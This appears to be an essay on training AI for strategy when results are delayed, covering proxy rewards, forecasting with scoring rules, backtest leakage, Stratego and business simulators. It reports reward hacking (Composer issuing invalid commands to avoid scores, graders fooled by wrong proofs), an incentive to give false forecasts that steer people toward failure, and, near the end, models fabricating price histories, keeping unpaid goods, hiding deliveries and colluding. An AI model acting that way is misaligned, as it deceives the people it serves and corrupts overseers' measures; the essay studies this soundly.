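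The drugs affected survival in a way that the surrogate didn't capture. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply from earlier heart attacks. A patient who had few extra beats because of the drug was therefore in more danger than one who had few without it, whereas surrogacy requires the risk to be the same in both cases. A model rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have prescribed the drugs despite the extra deaths.

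*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's warning too broadly, extending it to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence that the result carried over to them.

### Polls, money and market share under pressure

A campaign or a firm has many early signals, and most of them correlate with success in ordinary records. They become less reliable stand-ins for the final result when a learner searches for ways to raise them.

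| Signal | How a learner could raise it without improving the result | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Advertise just before the poll, so that the effect fades before the vote | Surrogacy |
| Money raised | Promise donors policies that cost votes | Surrogacy |
| Endorsements | Trade favours for endorsements that once went to strong candidates | Surrogacy and comparability |
| Votes counted so far | Get friendly counties to report first | Comparability |
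| Market share | Sell below cost | Surrogacy |

The donor's policy, like the heart drug, improves the signal but harms the result by a separate path. Selling below cost does the same to a firm by using up cash it may need later. Endorsements mislead for a different reason. In past records, they predict victory partly because endorsers choose candidates who are already likely to win, so buying an endorsement helps a weak candidate less than those records suggest.

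An early count predicts the final one only if counties report in roughly their usual order. In the 1948 Texas Senate primary, Lyndon Johnson's allies made the early count less reliable by holding back their totals.

Unconfoundedness is easier to maintain when a model samples its own actions, but training makes failures of comparability more harmful. Suppose each extra point in the polls used to bring 0.8 points in the vote, but now brings only 0.5. An index based on the old records would overestimate the vote gain by 0.3 points for a tactic that moves the polls by 1 point, and by 3 points for one that moves them by 10. Training favours the tactics that move the signal furthest, which are also the ones with the largest errors. It may even push the signal beyond the range of the records, where the index has no data.

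Using several signals makes cheating harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks but no buyers. Also measuring how long people spend on the website would probably expose it. Likewise, a trainer could combine polls with first-round votes and the number of small donors. A learner might still find a tactic that raises all of them, but it would have fewer to choose from.

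If a trainer uses shaping to reward every dollar raised, a campaign can keep collecting the reward by spending each dollar on fundraising that brings in another. Using cash in hand as the shaping potential prevents this, because spending a dollar removes the bonus earned by raising it. The trainer must also deduct the bonus for any cash left at the end and keep the vote in the campaign's reward.

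### Reward hacking in current training

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores highly on the proxy but fails at the task the proxy was meant to measure. It is common in the training of current models, including on tasks that people can check quickly.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write mathematical proofs using an automated grader. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026) reports that the scores rose steadily for hundreds of rounds. MiniMax then gave an independent expert 30 proofs that the grader had scored 0.99 out of 1 on average. Only 17% were correct, and a third were outright wrong. Even a grader that is reliable on ordinary proofs can fail on proofs that training has selected for high grades.

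Sometimes the problem is how trainers collect the scores. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding model on the reactions of real users. They originally discarded any attempt that included an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Song and colleagues also discarded some attempts, but only when a container had failed to start, which the model could not cause.

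Composer also learned to ask users unnecessary questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They argue that live users make such faults easier to catch, and Composer's users respond within an hour. If an AI political adviser learned to avoid risky decisions in the same way, people might not notice until the election.

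A bad proxy can also affect behaviour outside the setting where it was applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing fondness for goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit also grew in answers that didn't use it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

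Correcting each proxy as it fails may not be enough. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that models learned to predict what an evaluator would wrongly accept before they visibly cheated. When the evaluator changed, the models switched to whichever errors still earned reward. The predictive ability persisted even when a correct reward suppressed the cheating. Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

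### A test for any early signal

Five questions will expose most bad proxies:

1. Will the final result still be part of the reward? If so, reward changes in the signal and take the bonus back at the end. A poor signal may then slow learning, but it won't change the goal.
2. If not, did past actions that raised the signal also improve the result, and by the amount predicted? A correlation between the two isn't enough.
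3. What is the cheapest way to raise the signal, and what else would it do to the result?
4. Will training push the signal beyond the range in the records, or raise it by methods that nobody in the records used?
5. How soon can someone compare a random sample of high-scoring attempts with the real result? An expert can check 30 proofs, but checking 30 campaign plans means waiting for 30 elections.

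## Can forecasting be trained on how events turn out?

A trainer can score some parts of a strategy, including its forecasts, before the final result is known. If training on how events turn out produces good forecasters, forecasting can be learned without most of the obstacles to learning the rest of strategy.

### Scoring a probability

A single result can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, since such events should fail to happen three times in ten. A scoring rule can still make honest forecasts the best ones on average. The most common is the Brier score, the squared error that IARPA used in its tournament:

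penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast and y is the result, 1 or 0. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing.

| Forecast | Penalty if it passes | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is q, the average penalty works out as:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

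The first term comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if forecasting the true probability always gives a better average score than any other forecast. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is also strictly proper.

Simpler rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and result, a forecast of 100% for the bill would have an average penalty of 0.30, while an honest forecast of 70% would average 0.42. The usual reward for mathematics problems, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores probabilities, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained on it would be overconfident.

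Luck still makes learning slow. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores only 0.01 worse per question, on average, than one who says 70%, while the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. By the standard used for the test of campaign rallies, it takes about 660 independent questions to show which forecaster is better. Senate races alone would take 40 years to supply that many, but forecasters can also be tested on questions about any other subject.

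### Using past events to avoid the wait

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, so it doesn't include how later events turned out. If the outcome of a later event is already known, a trainer can ask the model to forecast it and score the forecast immediately. This is called backtesting.

Backtesting works only if the model can't find out the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak. One is through the choice of questions. If a trainer in 2025 uses only questions that already have answers, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers that leaked this way.

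Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Models' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, but gave the correct date in November once the researchers told it that its cutoff was later. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.) Instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

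Even a partial leak greatly distorts a forecast's score. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that did happen would have been 40%, for a penalty of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast halfway to the truth removes three quarters of the penalty. It also shows that the usual check for leaks, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, is uninformative. Four of five leading models did better on earlier questions, which is taken as a sign of leakage, even though all the questions had been settled after their cutoffs. The models did better because they legitimately knew more about events close to the cutoff.

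A model can learn the wrong skill from training questions that give away their answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence.

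Training can also leak answers, because a model that has learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it teaches the model to predict only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so leakage may be a small problem when questions cover many subjects and the model sees each one once.

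Backtesting has a stricter limit that better filtering can't remove. A model whose training text ends in January can practise in December on events up to eleven months ahead. To practise on ten-year forecasts, it would need training text that ended ten years ago, so it would know nothing about the decade before the decisions it was meant to advise on. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on questions that are still open and rewards them when the answers arrive. This prevents most leaks, but training again has to wait for the outcomes.

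### What training on results has achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. A later version added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They trained the model on the questions only once, in date order, because it would have memorized the answers by a second pass.

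On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215. The average of seven forecasts from the trained version scored 0.190, better than the 0.202 of o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Polymarket's own prices were still much more accurate, at 0.151, but the model's forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. In a simulation that placed one bet on every question, the model made $52 on stakes of $433, almost all of it on questions where the market was close to 50%.

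The standard form of GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, turned out to be unsuitable for forecasting because it divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 99% scores 0.01 better than one of 90% nine times in ten and 0.17 worse the tenth time, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. But dividing by the spread gives the small gains and the large loss equal weight, which favors the overconfident forecast. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it.

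Chandak and colleagues wanted questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, because guessing gets half of all evenly balanced yes/no questions right, which rewards a lot of bad reasoning. They obtained about 52,000 usable questions from 248,000 articles. At that rate, it takes about six days for five news outlets to supply the 660 questions needed to tell two forecasters apart.

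When the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of these questions, because a correct low-confidence guess earned hardly more than no answer. Adding a point for each correct answer cut this to 4% without distorting the model's probabilities. On 302 test questions from later months, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model.

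Later experiments confirm that the method works on larger models. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), training on settled events improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-weight model by 27%, and it then outperformed a model seven times its size. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Tetlock, compares five strictly proper rules as rewards, using 7,076 training questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule. A forecaster who gave every test question the average chance of a yes, 28.5%, would have scored 0.204, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over this simple baseline.

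These models were given their news rather than searching for it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that ran its own searches, and had it forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the answer was known. This produced 3,965 forecasts, nearly four per event. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, which ranges from 0 (best) to 2. Training on a single date per event reached only 0.668, and the benefit of extra dates was largest for forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Forecasts of the same event all depend on one outcome, which is partly luck, so four of them provide less training signal than forecasts of four separate events, but more than a single forecast.

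To test where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues also gave the same readers the articles that each version of the model had found. Better articles improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles improved them by about 0.06. So the model mainly got better at turning evidence into probabilities. Letting it keep a notebook from one date to the next didn't help, possibly because training gave a useful note no credit for the later forecasts it improved.

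### How good are AI forecasters compared with people?

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with Tetlock's superforecasters. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets.

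The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, human or AI, clearly beat that price, so a system could do well on those questions by copying it.

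Live contests avoid the first objection. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain the summer lead, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes another Metaculus contest, in which AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

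AI therefore caught up at a skill whose results are delayed and noisy, which counts against the strong version of the claim about strategy. It's less clear how much training on those results contributed. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. General improvements in language models probably helped as well. The experiments by Turtel, Chandak, Ye and their colleagues are better evidence about training because they compare the same model before and after it.

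### Why a good forecast may be bad advice

A strategist needs to know what will happen under each option. Answering "Will the strike end by June if the government sends a mediator?" requires a conditional forecast. If the government doesn't send one, a trainer has to discard the forecast, just as prediction markets refund the bets.

Scoring only the cases where the condition was met creates a second problem, because governments choose which strikes get a mediator. In this imaginary record of 200 strikes, they mostly choose the bitter ones.

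| Strike | Settled with a mediator | Settled without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Bitter | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Suppose a model can't tell which strikes are bitter. The forecasts with the best Brier score are then 50% with a mediator and 68% without. Both are accurate, and the model reports them honestly. But a minister who picks the option with the higher number won't send a mediator, even though mediation helps in every kind of strike.

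This is the same confounding that made attack advertising look harmful, and a proper scoring rule makes the problem worse by rewarding the misleading answer. For a strike with an even chance of being bitter, a mediator would raise the chance of settlement from 50% to 65%. A model that gave the minister those two useful numbers would incur an extra penalty of (0.65 − 0.50)², or about 0.02, whenever the government sent a mediator, and (0.50 − 0.68)², or about 0.03, whenever it didn't, so training would push the model away from them.

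Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections to show that a conditional forecast can be correct without describing a causal effect. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win in 2026 and then continues, "the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win" can be a correct forecast even if their policies do no harm. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

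Alexander describes a remedy, which is to add more conditions. Ten yes/no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. In the strike example, one extra fact would be enough. A model given data on which strikes were bitter would forecast 40% against 20% for those and give the right advice. But the facts that matter are often missing, as Gordon and colleagues found with Facebook's records. Alexander knows of no studies showing how well the remedy works for AI forecasters. The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision.

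Scoring forecasts can also reward dishonesty once people act on them. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has 5%. If the model forecasts these odds, the minister chooses A, and the model's average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead gives A a 1% chance, the minister chooses B, and the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The false forecast about A is never scored because nobody tries A. A scoring rule that guarantees honesty when the model only observes can therefore reward it, as an adviser, for steering people towards predictable failure. Backtests avoid this problem because the decision has already been made. In live use, a trainer could score only the forecasts for options chosen at random, which would also remove the confounding, but governments will rarely choose policies that way.

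### Grading a strategy memo after six months

A trainer could apply the same scores to written advice. Suppose a memo recommends that a company enter a new market, and gives a 70% chance that the main rival will cut its prices within three months, a 90% chance that the regulator will approve by June, and a 60% chance of 10,000 customers by December. The trainer can score each forecast once its date has passed. This provides feedback within months, while it may take years to learn whether the market was worth entering.

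But memos contain few forecasts. At ten per memo, 660 forecasts would take 66 memos. In practice it would take more, because one surprise, such as a recession, can make all ten wrong at once. As with campaign forecasts, someone other than the memo's author should set the questions, and a second forecaster should answer the same ones. Chandak and colleagues did not train on long-form forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

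The grade also covers only part of the advice. If the company rejects the advice, the forecasts about entry can't be graded, which leaves only those that don't depend on the decision, such as whether interest rates will rise. Good grades show that the author understood the situation, but not that the recommendation was the best one available. A model trained on them could learn to recommend whatever is easiest to predict.

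### Checks that need no result

Some errors are visible immediately. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, a bettor could sell it both bets for $1.10, pay out $1 on whichever came true, and keep 10 cents for certain. Conditional forecasts have to fit together too:

P(settled) = P(mediator) × P(settled | mediator) + P(no mediator) × P(settled | no mediator)

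With the numbers from the 200 strikes, this is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.59. A model that gives those conditional forecasts but puts the overall chance at 80% has made a mistake somewhere, and the trainer can tell before the strike ends.

Such checks are most valuable for distant events, whose outcomes take longest to learn. Chandak and colleagues applied them to questions about events as far off as 2028. Training on news questions with known outcomes had improved their model by 44% on a measure of how much a bettor could win by exploiting its contradictions, and by 19% on a second measure of consistency. They cite earlier work showing that consistent models also tend to be accurate.

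That correlation may not hold if models are rewarded for consistency. The misleading forecasts about mediators pass the test above perfectly. A model could pass every test of this kind by imagining one future in detail and predicting all of it with complete certainty. Paleka and colleagues describe a milder version of this as a way to win forecasting contests. In their example, a forecaster before the 2024 US election could have assumed one winner and answered every question about 2025 accordingly, with about an even chance of an excellent score.

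## Can games and simulated businesses replace real experience?

A model can learn to forecast from past events, but to compare decisions it has to try several from the same starting point, which a simulator allows. A board game can be simulated exactly. Its result comes late and depends partly on luck, so researchers can use games to test whether training copes with delay and noise when the model can replay decisions.

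### Learning Stratego from wins and losses

In the board game Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights an enemy piece, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Good players bluff and vary their moves at random, so the stronger player loses more often than in chess. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts but not that of the best human players.

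*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to outplay top human players at Stratego. It learned by self-play, playing both sides of each game while training made the moves that led to wins more likely. Ataraxos began with no knowledge of strategy and played 163 million games in a week. The games contained 208 billion moves, or about 1,300 each. By the rough rule that learning a task takes 16 attempts for each step, a game of that length takes about 20,000 attempts to learn. Ataraxos had about 8,000 times as many.

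A value function, which predicts the winner from the current position, helped to assign credit for individual moves. The opening arrangement of the pieces was scored only by the final result, which Sokota and colleagues found worked better than using predictions. That result came hundreds of moves later and depended partly on luck, but playing enough games made up for both problems.

Hidden information causes a further problem in self-play. If one version of a program bluffs often, the next learns to call its bluffs, and a later one stops bluffing. Opponents then stop expecting bluffs, and the program can start bluffing again without having improved. Sokota and colleagues prevented these cycles by penalising Ataraxos for straying too far from random play. They started training with a strong penalty and large changes to the program, then reduced both.

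Ataraxos also has to estimate what its opponent is hiding. A second neural network, the belief network, predicts the hidden pieces from the game so far. It trained on self-play games, where the simulator could supply the true rank of every piece. During a match, Ataraxos uses it to generate plausible arrangements of the enemy's pieces. It tries each possible move in those arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves, and uses the value function to judge the positions it reaches. It then raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Choosing a move this way takes about 1.3 seconds.

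Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in 20 games over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos was playing a fixed strategy, an advantage that few rivals in politics have. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, notes that he could look for weaknesses throughout the series. If the games had been independent, two equal players would have produced such a one-sided result less than 3 times in 10,000.

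Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes the Ataraxos team's estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, and adds that DeepNash played about 34 times as many games.

### What a game provides

Stratego has fixed rules, a complete list of legal moves and an undisputed winner. The trainers could reset the board at any time and see the hidden pieces. A political campaign can't be restarted, and its staff rarely find out what their rivals were planning, so a belief network for politics would have few correct answers to learn from. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

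Earlier systems had the same advantages. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five play for about 45 minutes. By then it had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

Self-play also works best when there are only two sides and one must lose. In such a game, some strategies are safe against any opponent, so a program that finds one by playing itself can use it against people. A player who needs allies has no such guarantee. Two copies of a program may learn to cooperate through signals that no human partner would understand.

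In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, often breaking their promises. Meta trained it on the messages and moves from about 40,000 games between people, and kept its plans close to what people would do. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Diplomacy is closer to politics than Stratego is, but its rules are fixed, and no one has a comparable set of records for Senate campaigns that includes the private conversations.

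### A simulated wholesale business

Businesses have no rulebook, so anyone who simulates one has to write the rules. Bansal and colleagues built SMB Bench, in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. They work for Oro AI, an AI-agent company, so they have an interest in showing that such simulators are useful. However, they published the runs, and many of their results reflect poorly on their own training method.

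Each simulated morning, the model starts a new conversation with only its notebook as a record of earlier days. It looks up sales and stock, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. It also decides whether to protect the firm's six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers, by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price whenever stock runs short. The only score, given at the end of the quarter, is the change in the value of the business.

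Some mistakes take weeks to show. Sales records understate demand when a shelf is empty, because they don't include what shoppers would have bought. Emergency purchases use up cash the firm will need for later orders. In some quarters, customers who receive too little start to order less, and after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, they have cut their orders by two thirds.

Bansal and colleagues ran six businesses under three conditions. In the normal quarters, customers keep ordering however badly the firm treats them. In the customer-loss quarters, they react to shortfalls. In the supplier-shock quarters, they also react to shortfalls, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21. Each business looks identical on the first morning under all three conditions, so the model has no information about which one applies. Comparing the conditions can therefore separate a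 response to the delayed effect from a habit the model would have shown anyway.

Sixteen models played each of these 18 tasks three times, which gave 859 valid runs.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | +$16,923 |
| Scripted expert | +$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 |
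| GPT-6 Luna (the lowest model) | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule estimates demand from the past 14 days and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet it, plus a small buffer. Only three models beat it on average, and none did so in every run. The scripted expert beat them all. It uses only information a human buyer could have, but it follows wholesalers' established practices and protects every customer from the first day, so its lead partly reflects knowledge that the models would have had to work out for themselves.

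### Noticing a problem without acting on it

The models' notes often described the problem correctly. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote a numerical demand forecast in its notes, it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days and planned a modest increase, but broccoli still ran out on nine of the next ten days. Bansal and colleagues could replay such episodes with the missing orders added. Profit rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, so the plans in the notes were good.

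The analysis of the slower effect on customers covered 323 quarters, played by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of those quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. The model both made that connection and extended protection to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted on it within three mornings.

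The 3.7% figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because a model that protected every customer from the start had nothing left to change. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was already protecting all customers, and GPT-6 Astra was protecting nearly all of them.

Comparing the paired conditions also helps test whether apparent learning is a response to customers. None of the nine models showed a reliably larger increase in protection when customers were reacting. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, extended its protection by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in the normal quarters, where it had no lost orders to respond to.

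Gemini 4 Argon responded well in one run. It had protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four and found that the protected customers were ordering as much as before, while the others had cut their orders by nearly half. It protected the other four that morning. Because it had treated some customers differently, it had a comparison group, so it didn't need to wait for the end of the quarter.

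More frequent results wouldn't necessarily fix the weakness that SMB Bench reveals. The models received informative signals within days or weeks and recorded some of them correctly, but they often didn't use their notes in later decisions.

### Training from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to overcome the weakness. They took quarters that stronger models had played, restored the business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four continuations had the same history and faced the same random events. Each scored 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise.

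In one group, the original run had lost $3,632. Two of Qwen's continuations lost $2,725 and $2,883, so they scored 1. The other two lost $3,725 and $3,737, and scored 0. One of these had stopped protecting customers, and the other had run out of cash. The advantage was:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / average score of the group

With two successes out of four, the average is 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. With only one success out of four, that success would get +3, which gives rare good decisions more weight.

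Scoring runs in dollars worked less well than the simpler score, even though a dollar score contains more information. A run that ended early because of a malformed command counted as a loss of about $65,000. Each run's advantage was its score minus the average of the other runs' scores, so if the three other runs each lost $20,000, each of those three got an advantage of +$15,000. Training then rewarded poor buying because another run had crashed. On the same starting states, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar scores but was at least 94% with the simpler score.

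The final training used just 64 continuations. Bansal and colleagues tested the model on a business they had kept out of training, using the same written instructions before and after training.

| Result over 12 quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter the model withdrew protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 (25%) | 1 (8%) |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
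| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The model became more consistent without becoming noticeably better at diagnosis. Profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. Chance could also easily explain the drop from three large losses to one. On the validation business, the trained model did better only because one untrained run failed and incurred a $25,000 penalty.

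Written instructions improved results more than training did. On the validation business, better instructions took the untrained model from an average loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly by preventing crashes, and training then raised the profit to $2,419. The researchers had worked out the most important rules in those instructions by studying the records of four other businesses, so up to this point they had learned more from the simulator than the model had.

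The model also planned poorly, so it relied on emergency purchases to keep its promises to customers. On the test business, it spent $11,868 a quarter on these purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Nearly 90% of the model's emergency spending was on goods it could have ordered earlier at wholesale prices. It had never practised the first two months of a quarter, because every continuation in its training started on day 60 or later.

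Bansal and colleagues had already tried two shortcuts that failed. The first used a proxy reward, scoring a model each day on how well it restocked onions that morning. The score rose, but profit over 90 days fell. Products share delivery trucks, storage and cash, so a good decision about onions could hurt the business as a whole. The second trained a model to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. The model became much better at predicting the next action, but 17 of its 24 test runs broke down and none beat the original. Copying may have failed because the records included the successful models' actions but not their private reasoning.

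### A software company

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a model runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, while competitors improve and customers' tastes change. The model never sees how satisfied customers are and has to infer it from cancellations, complaints and other records.

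Sixteen models played three times each, and only three of them ever finished a run with more than $1 million. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. A simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules made $15.8 million, more than any model did.

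This comparison is less damning to the models than it looks, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best one, whereas each model managed the company without practice. The result shows how valuable replay is, since a crude strategy selected by repeated trials beat far more capable systems that had one attempt per run. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so they don't show how the strategies would do in a different market.

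*CEO-Bench* is difficult for reasons besides long delays. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested lost money. But a shorter simulation also leaves less time to recover early spending, so this result doesn't show that the models would do equally badly without delays. Removing the competitors made the task much easier for the one model tested without them.

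The strongest models had some of the skills that strategy requires. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did, and spent more of their advertising budgets on the channels that worked best. Both still performed worse than the simple program.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether a model could keep doing simple tasks, such as ordering drinks and setting prices, for a long time. Performance often deteriorated as a run went on. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business.

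The best score on Vending-Bench in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor. According to the company's trend line, the record had been rising by about $822 a month. When Andon Labs launched the test, it estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The models can now stay on task for a simulated year, but even the best earns only about a quarter of that amount.

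The models earned some of their money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries from suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which rival models agreed on prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had suggested. Training on the final bank balance would reinforce this behaviour whenever it raised the balance, just as a win-or-lose reward would have reinforced the ballot fraud in Texas.

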